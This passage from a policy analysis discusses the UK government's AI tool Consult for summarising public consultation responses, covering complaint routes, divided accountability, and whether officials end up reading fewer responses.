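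The provision for complaints is weaker. DSIT writes in its record that Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and refers contributors to the department that ran the consultation. This is reasonable for objections to a policy. But even though Consult makes no decisions, leaving F out of a map could affect one, and F's writer could not complain without knowing about the omission. A simple remedy would be to let contributors look up their own response and its labels before the department finalises its analysis.

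Responsibility is similarly divided. The director of the Incubator for AI is responsible for the Consult tool, and the Department for Transport holds the human decision-maker accountable for policy. Turobov and Coyle want each department's accountable officer to approve the method as well. Ideally, one named official would also be responsible for how each consultation is interpreted, so that the people who built the software and the people who used its results can't each leave errors in the themes to the other.

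For contributors, the most important item is the explanation of how their views affected the decision. It is also the easiest to fake, because a department could write "We considered all views carefully" after any decision. A useful explanation would include the point raised, what the department did about it and why, even if the department rejected it.

### Reading everything, or reading less

The best argument for these tools is that they process responses that people might never read. The Department for Transport notes that government has analysed only a sample of the responses to some large consultations, whereas its tool processes every response. People also get tired and make mistakes. In DSIT's early labelling test, human readers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made no such errors. If analysis becomes cheap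 enough, departments might also consult more often.

But processing a response is different from considering it. The Scottish officials said they would prefer not to check every response in future, though they wanted some human checks. In May 2025 DSIT promised that officials would always review the themes and how responses are sorted into them. BetaNews reported in *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses* that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. Both statements can be true, because an official can review a dashboard without reading most of the responses it summarises.

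Whether officials read less depends on what they did before. A small team could read all the responses in a consultation the size of Scotland's, which had about 2,000, so relying on a dashboard would probably be a loss. For very large consultations, departments often pay outside consultants to do the analysis, so an official who can search the original responses in Consult may read more of them than before.

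Departments can also read more responses than they sometimes assume. At 23 seconds each, 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, or less than a working week for ten people. The true figure would be higher because some responses are long and the 23-second pace is for checking labels, not writing them from scratch. Still, in the benefits consultation, the department found 125 people to read tens of thousands of responses so that it could test its software.

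The Scottish officials reported that Consult gave them more time to think about what the responses meant for policy. The published evaluations do not measure how officials use this time or whether their decisions improve. A department could set aside some of it in advance for reading responses, starting with those the software could not place. Consult used the label "No Reason Given" 1,086 times in the Scottish consultation, and reading those responses would take about seven hours.
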